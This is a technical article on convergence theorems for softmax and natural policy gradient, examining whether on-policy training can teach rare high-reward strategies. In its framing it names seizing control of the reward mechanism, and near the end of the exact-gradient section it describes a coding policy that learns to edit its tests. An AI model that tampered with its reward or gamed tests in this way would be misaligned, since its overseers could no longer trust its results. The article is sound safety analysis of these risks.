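# Global convergence theorems for policy gradient and what finite training leaves out

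## How policy gradient learns from sampled behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Policy gradient is a family of methods for making that adjustment, and AI developers now use it widely to train language models. Global convergence theorems, most of them published since 2019, show that some versions of policy gradient approach the best achievable behavior if training goes on forever. "Global" means the best behavior overall, not merely a point where small adjustments stop helping.

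The theorems bear on a dispute about AI risk. Policy gradient learns from behavior that the system itself produces. Some writers find this reassuring, because a strategy the system never tries earns no reward, so training never reinforces it. But the theorems seem to imply that training eventually finds every rewarding strategy. Whether the two claims conflict depends on the update rule, which is short enough to work through by hand.

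### States, actions and expected return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the goal is to maximize the expected return, also called the value of the policy. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards,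 minus the expected return from following the policy from $s$ onward. A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state.

Most of the theorems concern softmax policies. Each action in each state has an adjustable score, its logit $\theta(s,a)$, and the policy makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(s,a')}}$$

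A policy is tabular if each state-action pair has its own logit, so that nothing learned about one pair carries over to another. As long as the logits are finite, every action has a probability above zero.

Policy gradient is gradient ascent on expected return: compute how the return would respond to a small change in each logit, then move every logit a little in the direction that helps. For the tabular softmax policy, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the response as

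$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the expected return and $d(s)$ is the visitation frequency, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. Because the formula is a product, one small factor can cancel a large one. If the policy never reaches a state, nothing about its behavior there changes. If it reaches the state but hardly ever takes the action, the push is tiny however good the action is: an action with probability 0.0001 and an advantage of 10 gets the same push as an action with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 0.002.

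Computing the exact policy gradient requires knowing the advantage of every action in every state, including actions the policy has never taken. Only an oracle or a complete model of the problem could supply these advantages, so real training estimates the gradient from samples.

### The update from a single sample

The simplest place to look at the sampled version is a bandit, a decision problem with a single state, in which each action pays a reward and nothing follows. (A language model answering one prompt fits the same mold if each complete response counts as one action.) The logarithm of an action's probability is its own logit minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator:

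$$\log \pi(c) = \theta(c) - \log \sum_{u} e^{\theta(u)}$$

Differentiate with respect to the logit of $c$ itself and the result is $1 - \pi(c)$. Differentiate with respect to the logit of any other action $j$ and the result is $-\pi(j)$. Now suppose that the policy draws action $c$ and receives reward $R$. Multiplying by the reward and by a step size $\eta$ gives the whole update:

$$\theta(c) \leftarrow \theta(c) + \eta\,(1 - \pi(c))\,R$$
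$$\theta(j) \leftarrow \theta(j) - \eta\,\pi(j)\,R \quad \text{for every other action } j$$

*Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical paper on bandits, analyzes this rule, and *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives it for a language model choosing its next token, with an advantage replacing the raw reward. In practice, developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, often an estimate of the average, so that an ordinary result produces little or no update. Li (2025) points out in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the changes to the logits always sum to zero, so an increase in one action's logit is matched by an equal net decrease across the others.

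In this example, a policy samples actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3999 and 0.0001, and the step size is 1. C represents the rare strategy. The table shows the probabilities after one update, depending on the sampled action and its reward.

| Action | Before | A drawn, reward 1 | A drawn, reward −1 | C drawn, reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.769 | 0.403 | 0.551 |
| B | 0.3999 | 0.230 | 0.597 | 0.449 |
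| C | 0.0001 | 0.000086 | 0.00010013 | 0.00045 |

When A yields a reward of 1, C loses about 14 percent of its probability. Almost all of the loss comes from the softmax denominator, which grows by 16 percent because A's exponential has grown. C's own logit falls by 0.0001. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where raising the probability of one correct path suppresses every unsampled token, including valid alternatives.

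When A receives a reward of −1, nearly all the probability it loses goes to B. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the general rule that a negative update raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. B's logit therefore rises by 0.3999, while C's rises by 0.0001. Punishing common behavior mostly promotes the next most common behavior rather than rare behavior.

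The update does change the probability of an unsampled action, but the change does not depend on that action's reward. In both cases where the policy drew A, C would have ended at the same probability whether its reward was zero or a million, because C's reward does not appear in the calculation.

When the policy does draw C, the factor $1 - \pi(c)$ is almost 1, compared with 0.4 for A, and a single reward of 1 multiplies C's probability by about four and a half. The average wait for the next C drops from 10,000 draws to about 2,200. This large jump depends on the step size of 1. With a step size of 0.01, the same draw would raise C's probability by only about 1.5 percent, and the policy would need many such draws before C became likely. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes this slow process in language models, where a token with low initial probability but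 high reward can gain probability through occasional samples during prolonged training, at the expense of the token that had been ahead.

On average, the one-sample update equals the exact gradient. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves this by weighting each possible update by the probability of drawing its action. The expected change in an action's logit is then that action's probability times its advantage, which is the exact formula. But individual updates can differ greatly from the average. Suppose A and B each give a reward of 1, C gives 10, and the policy draws C with probability 0.0001. Each draw of A or B lowers C's logit by 0.0001, and a draw of C raises it by almost 10. The average change is a gain of 0.0009, so the exact gradient raises C's logit at every step, while learning from samples lowers it at almost every step until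 a rare draw of C raises it sharply.

### The sampled-behavior argument

The comforting argument can now take a more careful form. It has three premises.

1. In policy gradient, information about reward enters training only through behavior that the current policy samples.
2. A behavior that the policy has not sampled therefore receives no reinforcement for the reward it would have earned.
3. Extreme strategies, such as seizing control of the mechanism that issues the reward, have very low probability under the policy that training starts from.

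The conclusion is that policy gradient will not teach extreme strategies.

The first premise is a fair description of current practice. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training on tasks where a program can check the answer), notes that the model generates all the training data itself, both correct and incorrect, whereas ordinary fine-tuning imitates demonstrations from elsewhere. The third premise is an empirical guess about a particular model and strategy, which no theorem will settle. The conclusion is ambiguous because "will not teach" might refer to one update, one training run, or any amount of training, and these are very different claims.

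The modest claim is that a single update reinforces only behavior in its batch. For a tabular policy, this follows from the arithmetic above if "reinforces" means "strengthens because of the reward it earned." C's probability can still rise or fall as a side effect. The claim needs more care for a neural network, which shares parameters between behaviors, so reinforcing one response can also strengthen similar, unsampled responses.

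The finite-run claim says that a training run of realistic length is unlikely to find and reinforce a sufficiently rare behavior. If the behavior has a fixed probability $p$ and the run draws $N$ independent samples, the chance of missing it every time is

$$(1-p)^N$$

For C, with $p = 0.0001$, the chance of a complete miss is about 90 percent after 1,000 samples, 37 percent after 10,000, and less than one in 20,000 after 100,000. A complete miss stops being likely at around $N = 1/p$ samples. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use the complementary formula, the chance of at least one success, to measure which problems a language model can solve within a fixed number of attempts. They note that a softmax gives every finite response a positive probability, but that many correct responses have probabilities so small that they are effectively never sampled. *Verifier-Induced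 Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a version of the finite-run claim about training, that learning one task can leave successful behaviors for a later task "too rare to sample and reinforce" within a fixed budget of rollouts (complete sampled attempts).

The chance of missing a behavior depends heavily on $p$. A run of ten million samples has about a 99 percent chance of missing a one-in-a-billion behavior, and almost no chance of missing a one-in-a-million behavior. Anyone who relies on the finite-run claim therefore needs a rough idea of $p$ for the behavior they are worried about, and intuitions about "very unlikely" do not distinguish well between these two cases. The formula also treats $p$ as constant, but $p$ changes during training. Rewards for common behavior lower it, as they did for C, though in a network with shared parameters they might also raise it.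 And since sampling a behavior once may make it only slightly more likely, a run can find a behavior without learning it.

The much stronger limit claim is that a behavior that starts out rare is never learned, however long training lasts. The formula above does not support it, because for any fixed $p$ above zero the chance of a complete miss shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows. For the limit claim to hold, $p$ would have to fall quickly during training. Suppose that C's probability halved after every draw, from 0.0001 to 0.00005 and so on. The chances of drawing C would then add up to no more than 0.0002 over an endless run, so C would very probably never appear. *Anchored Policy Optimization* describes a loop of roughly this kind, in which valid alternatives lose probability, the policy samples them less, and the signal that could have restored them disappears. However, the alternatives in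 that analysis are also correct, so a policy can drop them without losing reward, whereas the limit claim concerns a behavior that earns more reward than whatever displaces it.

### Why the theorems seem to contradict the limit claim

Suppose that the rare behavior, C, is the best one available. If training converges to the best achievable expected reward, the probability of C must approach 1, however small it was at the start. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved convergence of this kind for tabular softmax policies, under a condition on the starting states. That proof doesn't refute the limit claim about sampled behavior, because it uses exact gradients, which take account of C's reward at every step whether or not anyone draws C. *Small steps no more* uses only sampled rewards and the one-sample rule above, and it shows that the limit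 claim is false for bandits with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and no two actions tied in average reward. In these problems, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, at any constant step size. But neither theorem gives the number of updates needed to discover that action. In their table of how many updates various methods need, Agarwal and colleagues enter a formula for the other methods but only the word "asymptotic" for plain softmax policy gradient, because its guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many updates and not for any particular number of them. A behavior can therefore be certain to win eventually and still be very unlikely to appear in any run that a developer could afford.

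## Proofs that exact policy gradients reach an optimal policy

Gradient ascent on a complicated function is usually guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero, which could be the highest peak, a lower peak or a flat stretch. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this was the folklore guarantee for policy gradient before their paper. Their theorem for softmax policies gives a much stronger guarantee under five conditions.

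- The problem has finitely many states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1.
- The policy is a tabular softmax with finite starting logits.
- Every update follows the exact gradient of expected return, averaged over a distribution $\mu$ of starting states.
- The distribution $\mu$ gives every state a positive probability.
- The step size $\eta$ is constant and no larger than $(1-\gamma)^3/8$.

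Under these conditions, the policy's value in every state approaches the best achievable value there as the number of updates goes to infinity, whatever the starting policy. The conditions require a very small step size (at most 0.000125 when $\gamma = 0.9$), but *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the theorem to any constant step size.

### Why a vanishing gradient proves little

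Expected return is not a concave function of the logits, even for bandits. If it were, any policy with zero gradient would be optimal. The softmax also makes the gradient tiny at many bad policies.

In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy chooses the best one with probability $2\epsilon$ and splits the rest between the other two. Its expected reward is about 1 below the maximum, yet the norm of the gradient there is at most $3\epsilon$, or 0.0003 when $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

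Any nearly deterministic policy has this problem, whether it favors a good action or a bad one. The favored action has an advantage close to zero because its value largely determines the average it is compared with. The other actions may have large advantages, but the gradient multiplies them by tiny probabilities. The proof cannot exclude such policies, because a softmax policy approaches a deterministic optimal policy only as the differences between logits grow without limit. It must therefore distinguish logit differences that grow in favor of the best action from those that grow in favor of a mediocre one.

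### Ruling out a suboptimal limit

Agarwal and colleagues first show that, with a small enough step, no update lowers the policy's value in any state. Since rewards are at most 1, the value also cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it must converge. The value of taking each action converges for the same reason.

Next, the gradient must tend to zero. Expected return is a smooth function of the logits, so its slope cannot change abruptly, and a gradient that stayed large would eventually raise the return above its upper bound.

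Now suppose that the limit is suboptimal. Then in some state $s$ there is an action C whose value stays above the policy's limiting value. The gradient for C's logit is proportional to the product of how often the policy visits $s$, C's probability and C's advantage. This product tends to zero, but the advantage stays above some positive number. The visitation frequency also stays at or above $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, because training episodes start in $s$ with probability $\mu(s) > 0$. So C's probability must tend to zero.

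Yet C's logit is rising, because its advantage is positive. Its probability can go to zero only if the logits of some competing actions grow without bound. Actions worse than the policy's limiting value have falling logits, so these competitors must have values exactly equal to that limit. Specifically, the proof shows that the sum of the logits of the competitors that stay more probable than C would have to go to infinity.

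The contradiction arises because the advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero. C contributes a positive amount to this sum. The contributions of the worse actions, and of any matching actions that have fallen behind C, eventually become negligible compared with C's. The leading competitors must therefore contribute a negative amount, so every late update lowers the sum of their logits. That sum then cannot go to infinity, so no such C exists and the limit is optimal.

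In the earlier three-action bandit, A and B each give a reward of 1, and C's reward of 10 raises the average to 1.0009. With a step size of 1, an exact gradient step therefore lowers A's logit by 0.00054 and B's by 0.00036. However rare C becomes, the average stays slightly above 1, so exact gradient ascent never settles on A and B.

### What "sufficient exploration" means here

The proof used the condition $\mu(s) > 0$, which means that training starts in every state some of the time, to ensure that every state keeps being visited. Mei and colleagues adopt the same condition and call it "sufficient exploration", though it places no requirement on how the policy chooses actions.

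Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the condition was necessary. Mei and colleagues answered with a problem made of separate bandits, where every action leads back to the same state. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient there is zero at every update, so the policy there never changes. Mei and colleagues left the question open for problems in which, under any policy, the system eventually settles into a single connected group of states.

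Whether language model training meets the condition depends on what counts as a state. If each complete response is one action, each prompt is a state, and training only has to use every prompt. If each token is an action, every partial response is also a state, and training that always starts from the prompt fails the condition because it never starts from a partial response.

A positive starting probability may still be very small, and this affects speed. Agarwal and colleagues measure the problem with the distribution mismatch coefficient:

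$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends in state $s$. If an optimal policy spends 10 percent of its time in a state where training starts with probability 0.0001, the coefficient is at least 1,000. Several of their bounds on the number of updates contain the square of the coefficient, which is at least a million in this case. If training starts uniformly across all states, the coefficient is at most the number of states. Making it much smaller requires some knowledge of which states an optimal policy visits, which is part of what training is supposed to discover.

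Their example of what goes wrong without coverage is a long chain of states with a reward only at the far end. One of four actions moves forward and the other three move back. Training always starts at the near end, so the coefficient is infinite. The parameters are the action probabilities themselves rather than logits. If the policy moves forward with probability below 1/4 in every state along a chain of length $H$, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 100$ that is about one in a trillion, even though the policy is far from optimal. A gradient estimated from samples would almost always be exactly zero, because the policy would almost never reach the reward. The bound applies even to the exact gradient, which points the right way but is so small that rounding errors in a computer could swamp it.

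### A rate that depends on the optimal action's lowest probability

Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the number of updates plain softmax policy gradient needs could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states. Mei and colleagues then proved that, after $t$ updates, the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

The bandit version of the argument is short. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the best reward and the policy's expected reward after $t$ updates, and let $a^*$ be the best action. Mei and colleagues show that the length of the gradient is at least $\pi_t(a^*)\,\delta_t$. So a large gap does force a large gradient, provided that the best action is not too rare. With their step size of 2/5, each update raises expected reward by at least one fifth of the gradient's squared length. If $c$ is the lowest probability that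 the best action ever has during training, then

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t - \frac{c^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta_t \le \frac{5}{c^2\, t}$$

For problems with many states, the bound has the same form, with extra factors that depend on the number of states, the discount and the starting distribution. The constant $c$ is now the lowest probability that the policy ever gives to the optimal action in any state.

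The weak point is $c$. Mei and colleagues know that it is above zero because the optimal action's probability is never zero and, by the earlier convergence theorem, approaches 1. The probability therefore has a positive minimum, but this argument doesn't show how large that minimum is. From a uniform start over $K$ actions, they can show that $c$ is at least $1/K$. From other starting points, the probability may fall before it rises, and nobody can determine $c$ from the initial policy.

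Their experiment shows how much the starting probabilities can affect convergence time. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Both actions are far better than the average at the start, but the second-best has five times the probability, so its gradient is much larger. Once it dominates, the best action's advantage is only about 0.1, and the gradient multiplies that by a small probability, so the policy changes slowly.

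The bound is also loose. Since $c$ is at most 0.01 from the bad start, the bound cannot guarantee a gap below 0.1 until after 500,000 updates. But its dependence on $t$ cannot be improved, because Mei and colleagues prove that plain softmax policy gradient, with step sizes of at most 1, eventually closes the gap no faster than a constant divided by $t$.

### Natural policy gradient

Ordinary policy gradient is slow to promote rare actions because it multiplies each action's advantage by the action's probability. Natural policy gradient (NPG) removes that factor by multiplying the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix. NPG therefore measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than by how far it moves the logits.

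For a tabular softmax policy, the part of this matrix that concerns state $s$ is $d(s)\,(\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top)$, where $\pi$ is the list of action probabilities in that state. Multiply it by the list of advantages $A(s,\cdot)$. The term containing $\pi^\top A$ disappears, because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero, and what remains for each action is $d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$. This is the ordinary gradient times $1-\gamma$. Running the calculation backwards, the inverse matrix turns the ordinary gradient into $A/(1-\gamma)$, apart from a shift that leaves the probabilities alone. The update is therefore

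$$\theta(s,a) \leftarrow \theta(s,a) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A(s,a), \qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, A(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The visitation frequency and the action's probability both cancel, so an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets the same increase in its logit whether the policy chooses it half the time or once in a billion attempts.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that after $T$ of these updates, starting from a uniform policy, the shortfall in value is at most

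$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\, T}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. If the step size is at least $(1-\gamma)^2\log|\mathcal{A}|$, NPG comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 2,000 updates, regardless of the number of states or actions. The mismatch coefficient does not appear. (The work inside each update still grows with the number of states and actions, because someone has to supply an advantage for every pair.)

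The proof bounds the sum, over all updates, of how far the policy's value falls short of the optimum. Whenever there is a shortfall, an update must either move the policy closer to an optimal one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or increase its value. From a uniform start, the divergence from an optimal policy is at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, and the value can never rise by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The sum of the shortfalls is therefore bounded, and since the value never decreases, the latest shortfall is no larger than the average.

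For other starting policies, the same proof works with the initial divergence in place of $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. In a bandit with one best action of initial probability $p$, this divergence is $\log(1/p)$, which is about 9 when $p$ is one in ten thousand and only about 21 when $p$ is one in a billion. The table gives the approximate number of exact updates each method needs in the three-action bandit before C has a probability of one half. The rewards are divided by ten to fit the theorems' range, making them 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the step size is 2/5.

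| Starting probability of C | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18,000 | 26 |
| 1 in a million | 1.8 million | 39 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8 billion | 58 |

With exact gradients, C's probability is certain to rise here, but plain policy gradient takes a number of updates proportional to $1/p$, about as many as the number of draws needed to see C once by chance. Under NPG, the number of updates barely depends on $p$.

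### What regularization adds

Another way to speed up convergence is to penalize policies that make some actions very improbable. Agarwal and colleagues use a log barrier, which adds to the objective a small multiple of the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over all states and actions. Since the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, no action can disappear. At any point where the gradient of the new objective is small enough, every action with a positive advantage must have a probability of at least $1/(2|\mathcal{A}|)$. A small gradient then does imply a nearly optimal policy, and the convergence time becomes polynomial:

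$$T \ge \frac{320\,|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2}\, D_\infty^2$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. "Polynomial" can still be enormous. For 10 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 320 trillion updates even with the mismatch coefficient at its minimum of 1. This is a worst-case ceiling and real runs may finish far sooner, but it is not a number that would reassure or alarm anyone about actual training.

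Entropy regularization is more common in practice. It gives the policy a bonus for randomness, scaled by a temperature $\tau$. Its penalty for making actions rare is milder, because entropy always lies between 0 and $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Mei and colleagues still prove a linear rate, meaning the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor with each update. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends a linear rate to a broader class of problems.

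However, the fast convergence is to a different policy. In a bandit, the entropy-regularized optimum gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. With rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, a temperature of 0.1 gives C 99.98 percent of the probability, but a temperature of 1 gives it only 55 percent. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, bound the resulting loss of value by $\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$. Reducing the temperature during training might recover the original optimum, but Mei and colleagues have only partial results for that. They also caution against treating entropy as a solution to exploration, because it spreads probability without regard to which actions remain uncertain.

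### Whether the policy itself settles

All of these theorems concern the policy's value, which can converge while the policy keeps shifting probability among equally good actions. In *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, Li and Wei (2026) prove that the policy also converges, to one particular optimal policy, for a family of algorithms that includes NPG. In policy mirror descent, each update chooses the policy that scores best on the current action values, minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. NPG uses the KL divergence as the penalty. The result holds for a broad class of penalties and any constant step size, assuming exact action values and, for NPG, a starting policy that gives every action a positive probability.

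With the squared-distance penalty, the policy becomes exactly optimal after finitely many updates and then stops changing. With NPG's penalty, the probabilities of inferior actions keep shrinking but never reach zero, and the limiting policy gives every optimal action a positive probability.

In a bandit, NPG multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarding actions by the same factor at every update, so their ratio never changes. If one starts out 10,000 times as likely as the other, it remains so in the limit. Convergence to an optimal policy therefore favors a rare strategy only if it earns strictly more reward than the alternatives.

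### What the exact gradient supplies

In the table above, C's probability rises from one in a billion to one half without C ever being sampled, because the exact gradient includes C's reward from the first update. NPG depends even more on this information, because it doesn't scale each action's advantage by the action's probability.

Cen and Chi assume exact gradients and values throughout their survey to isolate the optimization problem. *Structure Matters* (2024) calls this "a strong assumption for practical use but standard for a rigorous analysis." Computing an exact gradient is infeasible for language models because it would require the reward of every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens.

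These theorems assume exact gradients, with no sampling, so they cannot refute the sampled-behavior argument. They do show that, for tabular softmax policies with full state coverage, the shape of the objective cannot keep policy gradient permanently stuck on a mediocre strategy, which removes a different reason for comfort. If a rewarding strategy remains undiscovered in that setting, the cause must be missing information or too few updates.

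In these theorems, "optimal" means optimal for the reward function $r(s,a)$ used in training, even if that function doesn't capture what its designers intended. Suppose that a coding task gives a reward of 1 when a set of tests passes, and that one available action is to edit the tests. If an honest solution also passes every time, both actions earn the same reward, and an optimal policy can use either. If the honest solution sometimes fails and editing the tests never does, editing earns a higher average reward, and the theorems guarantee convergence to the policy that edits the tests.

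## Proofs that convergence can take impractically long

Most of the waiting time under the $1/t$ rate for plain softmax policy gradient comes from the constant $c$, the lowest probability that the optimal action ever has. For example, suppose a bandit has two actions, one of which gives 0.1 more reward than the other. The policy initially chooses the better action one time in a million, and every update follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1.

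Let $p$ be the probability of the better action and $\Delta$ the reward gap. The better action's advantage is $(1-p)\Delta$ and the other's is $-p\Delta$. After weighting by probability, each update raises the better action's logit by $\Delta p(1-p)$ and lowers the other's by the same amount. The difference between the logits, which equals the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore grows by $2\Delta p(1-p)$. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so, treating the updates as continuous,

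$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

A rare action pays for its rarity twice. The gradient is small because it weights the advantage by $p$, and the softmax then turns each unit of logit into very little probability. Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ gives the time to reach one half:

$$t = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

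For small $p_0$ the first term dominates, giving about 5 million updates. NPG adds $\Delta$ to the log-odds at every update, whatever $p$ is, so they rise from −13.8 to zero in about 138 updates.

| Probability of the better action | Policy gradient updates | NPG updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 2.5 million | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5 million | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.995 million | 69 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 million | 138 |

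With plain policy gradient, the first doubling takes half of the run. After 99.9 percent of the run, average reward has risen by only 0.0001, and the rest of the increase takes about 5,000 updates. Someone watching the reward curve would see a flat line and might reasonably conclude that training had finished.

Since the exact gradient takes the better action's reward into account from the first update, missing information is not the cause of this delay.

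### Plateaus near mediocre policies

In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), Mei, Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger bandits. They ran exact policy gradient on 20 six-action problems with random rewards and random starting policies. After 30,000 updates, the best action had a probability of at least 0.99 in some runs, while in others the policy was still close to always choosing a worse action. The slow runs eventually converged to the best action, as the convergence theorem guarantees, but they took many orders of magnitude longer.

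To measure the effect of the initial policy, they used bandits in which every action except the best has the same reward, $\Delta$ below the best. They counted a policy as having escaped once its shortfall in reward stayed below $0.9\Delta$. The escape time was inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability, matching the $1/p_0$ term in the two-action formula.

Their theorem says that for any step sizes up to 1 there is a starting policy from which exact policy gradient cannot escape a bad region before

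$$t_0 = \frac{C}{\Delta \cdot \pi_1(a^*)}$$

where $\pi_1(a^*)$ is the best action's initial probability and $C$ is some positive constant. Taken alone this is a fairly weak statement, because it promises only that a bad start exists and gives no value for $C$. In the two-action example, $C$ comes out at about one half. The theorem also leaves open whether much larger steps would help. Mei and colleagues tried large learning rates and normalized gradients, and neither worked well even in simple bandits.

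A large number of actions can also make convergence slow, even without an unlucky start, since at least one of a million actions must have a probability of one in a million or less. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, on some problems, gradient ascent with a softmax policy stays in a suboptimal region for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions.

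The plateaus also appear outside bandits. Mei and colleagues tested a small grid world with four rooms, where one goal gave a reward of 1.0 and four others gave 0.7. They used a neural network policy with 64 hidden units and computed its gradient exactly. Plain policy gradient easily got stuck on plateaus caused by the lower-reward goals.

"Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax" traces the delay to the softmax and proposes the escort transform, which makes each action's probability proportional to $|\theta(a)|^q$ for some power $q \ge 1$. The factor $\pi(a)$ in the gradient then becomes $\pi(a)^{1-1/q}$. With $q = 2$, an action with probability one in a million has a factor of one in a thousand. The escort version reached the best policy quickly in a grid world and in bandits with up to 100 actions. The rewards and available actions were the same for both transforms, so the plateau came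 from the way the softmax turns parameters into probabilities.

### How training can make the best action rarer

In the two-action example, $p$ never falls, but with three actions it can, even under exact gradients. For example, if the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy chooses the best action 1 percent of the time, the second-best 94 percent and the worst 5 percent, the average reward is 0.861. The second-best action has an advantage of 0.039, only because the worst action lowers the average. The best action has a larger advantage of 0.139, but after weighting by probability, its logit rises by only 0.0014, while the second-best action's rises by 0.0367. As a result, the best action's probability falls by about 3 percent in one update, even though its logit rises.

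Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. (A corner is a policy that puts all its probability on one action.) Near the corner for the second-best action, the best action's logit grows faster than the second-best's only if

$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{worst})} \ge \frac{r_2 - r_3}{2(r_1 - r_2)}$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the three rewards in descending order. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the best action has to be four times as likely as the worst. If the second-best reward were 0.99, it would have to be about 45 times as likely. A strategy that is only slightly better than an established one therefore tends to lose ground until the policy has nearly stopped taking its worst actions, and by then it may be very rare.

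### Delays that compound from state to state

So far the damage has depended on an awkward start. Gen Li, Wei, Chi, Gu and Chen (2023) proved that a good start does not prevent it. Cen and Chi restate their theorem: for any discount factor above 0.96 and any sufficiently large number of states, there is a Markov decision process on which softmax policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

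updates to bring its value within 0.15 of the best in every state. A bound of the same form holds for getting the average error across states down to 0.07. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. This is worse than the exponential growth that Agarwal and colleagues had conjectured, because the exponent itself grows exponentially as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The problem has a chain-like structure, with at most three actions in each state. The policy starts uniform, so every action, including the best one, begins with a probability of at least one third. Training starts from every state equally often, so no state is poorly covered at the start, and the gradients are exact, so there is no noise.

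The policy has to learn the states in order, because the optimal action in a later state is better than the alternatives only if the policy already behaves well in an earlier one. Until then, training correctly lowers that action's probability. By the time the policy has learned the earlier state, the action has become rare, and raising its probability again takes a long time.

The delay would be tolerable in a state with two actions. If a gap of fixed size works against an action for $T$ updates and then reverses, the action recovers its old probability in another $T$ updates. Convergence takes much longer in the construction, because each state's convergence time exceeds roughly the 1.5th power of an earlier state's. Leaving out constant factors, a state that takes 1,000 updates leads to one that takes 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The number of these steps grows in proportion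 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which makes the bound doubly exponential.

This supports the finite-run claim in one respect. Developers cannot assume that a long run will find the best strategy just because the gradient leaves nothing out, or because the necessary actions were common at the start. A behavior's initial probability is also a poor guide to how long it will take to learn.

The theorem is weak evidence about any particular run, though. It shows that at least one very slow problem exists, which Gen Li and colleagues designed for the purpose, but it gives no reason to think that such problems are typical. The theorem, as Cen and Chi state it, also establishes only that suitable constants exist, and their values greatly affect the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $(c_1/\eta)|\mathcal{S}|^2$ if $c_2$ is 0.01, and $(c_1/\eta)|\mathcal{S}|^{1024}$ if $c_2$ is 0.1. The number of states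 must also be at least another constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, a factor that equals a trillion at this discount.

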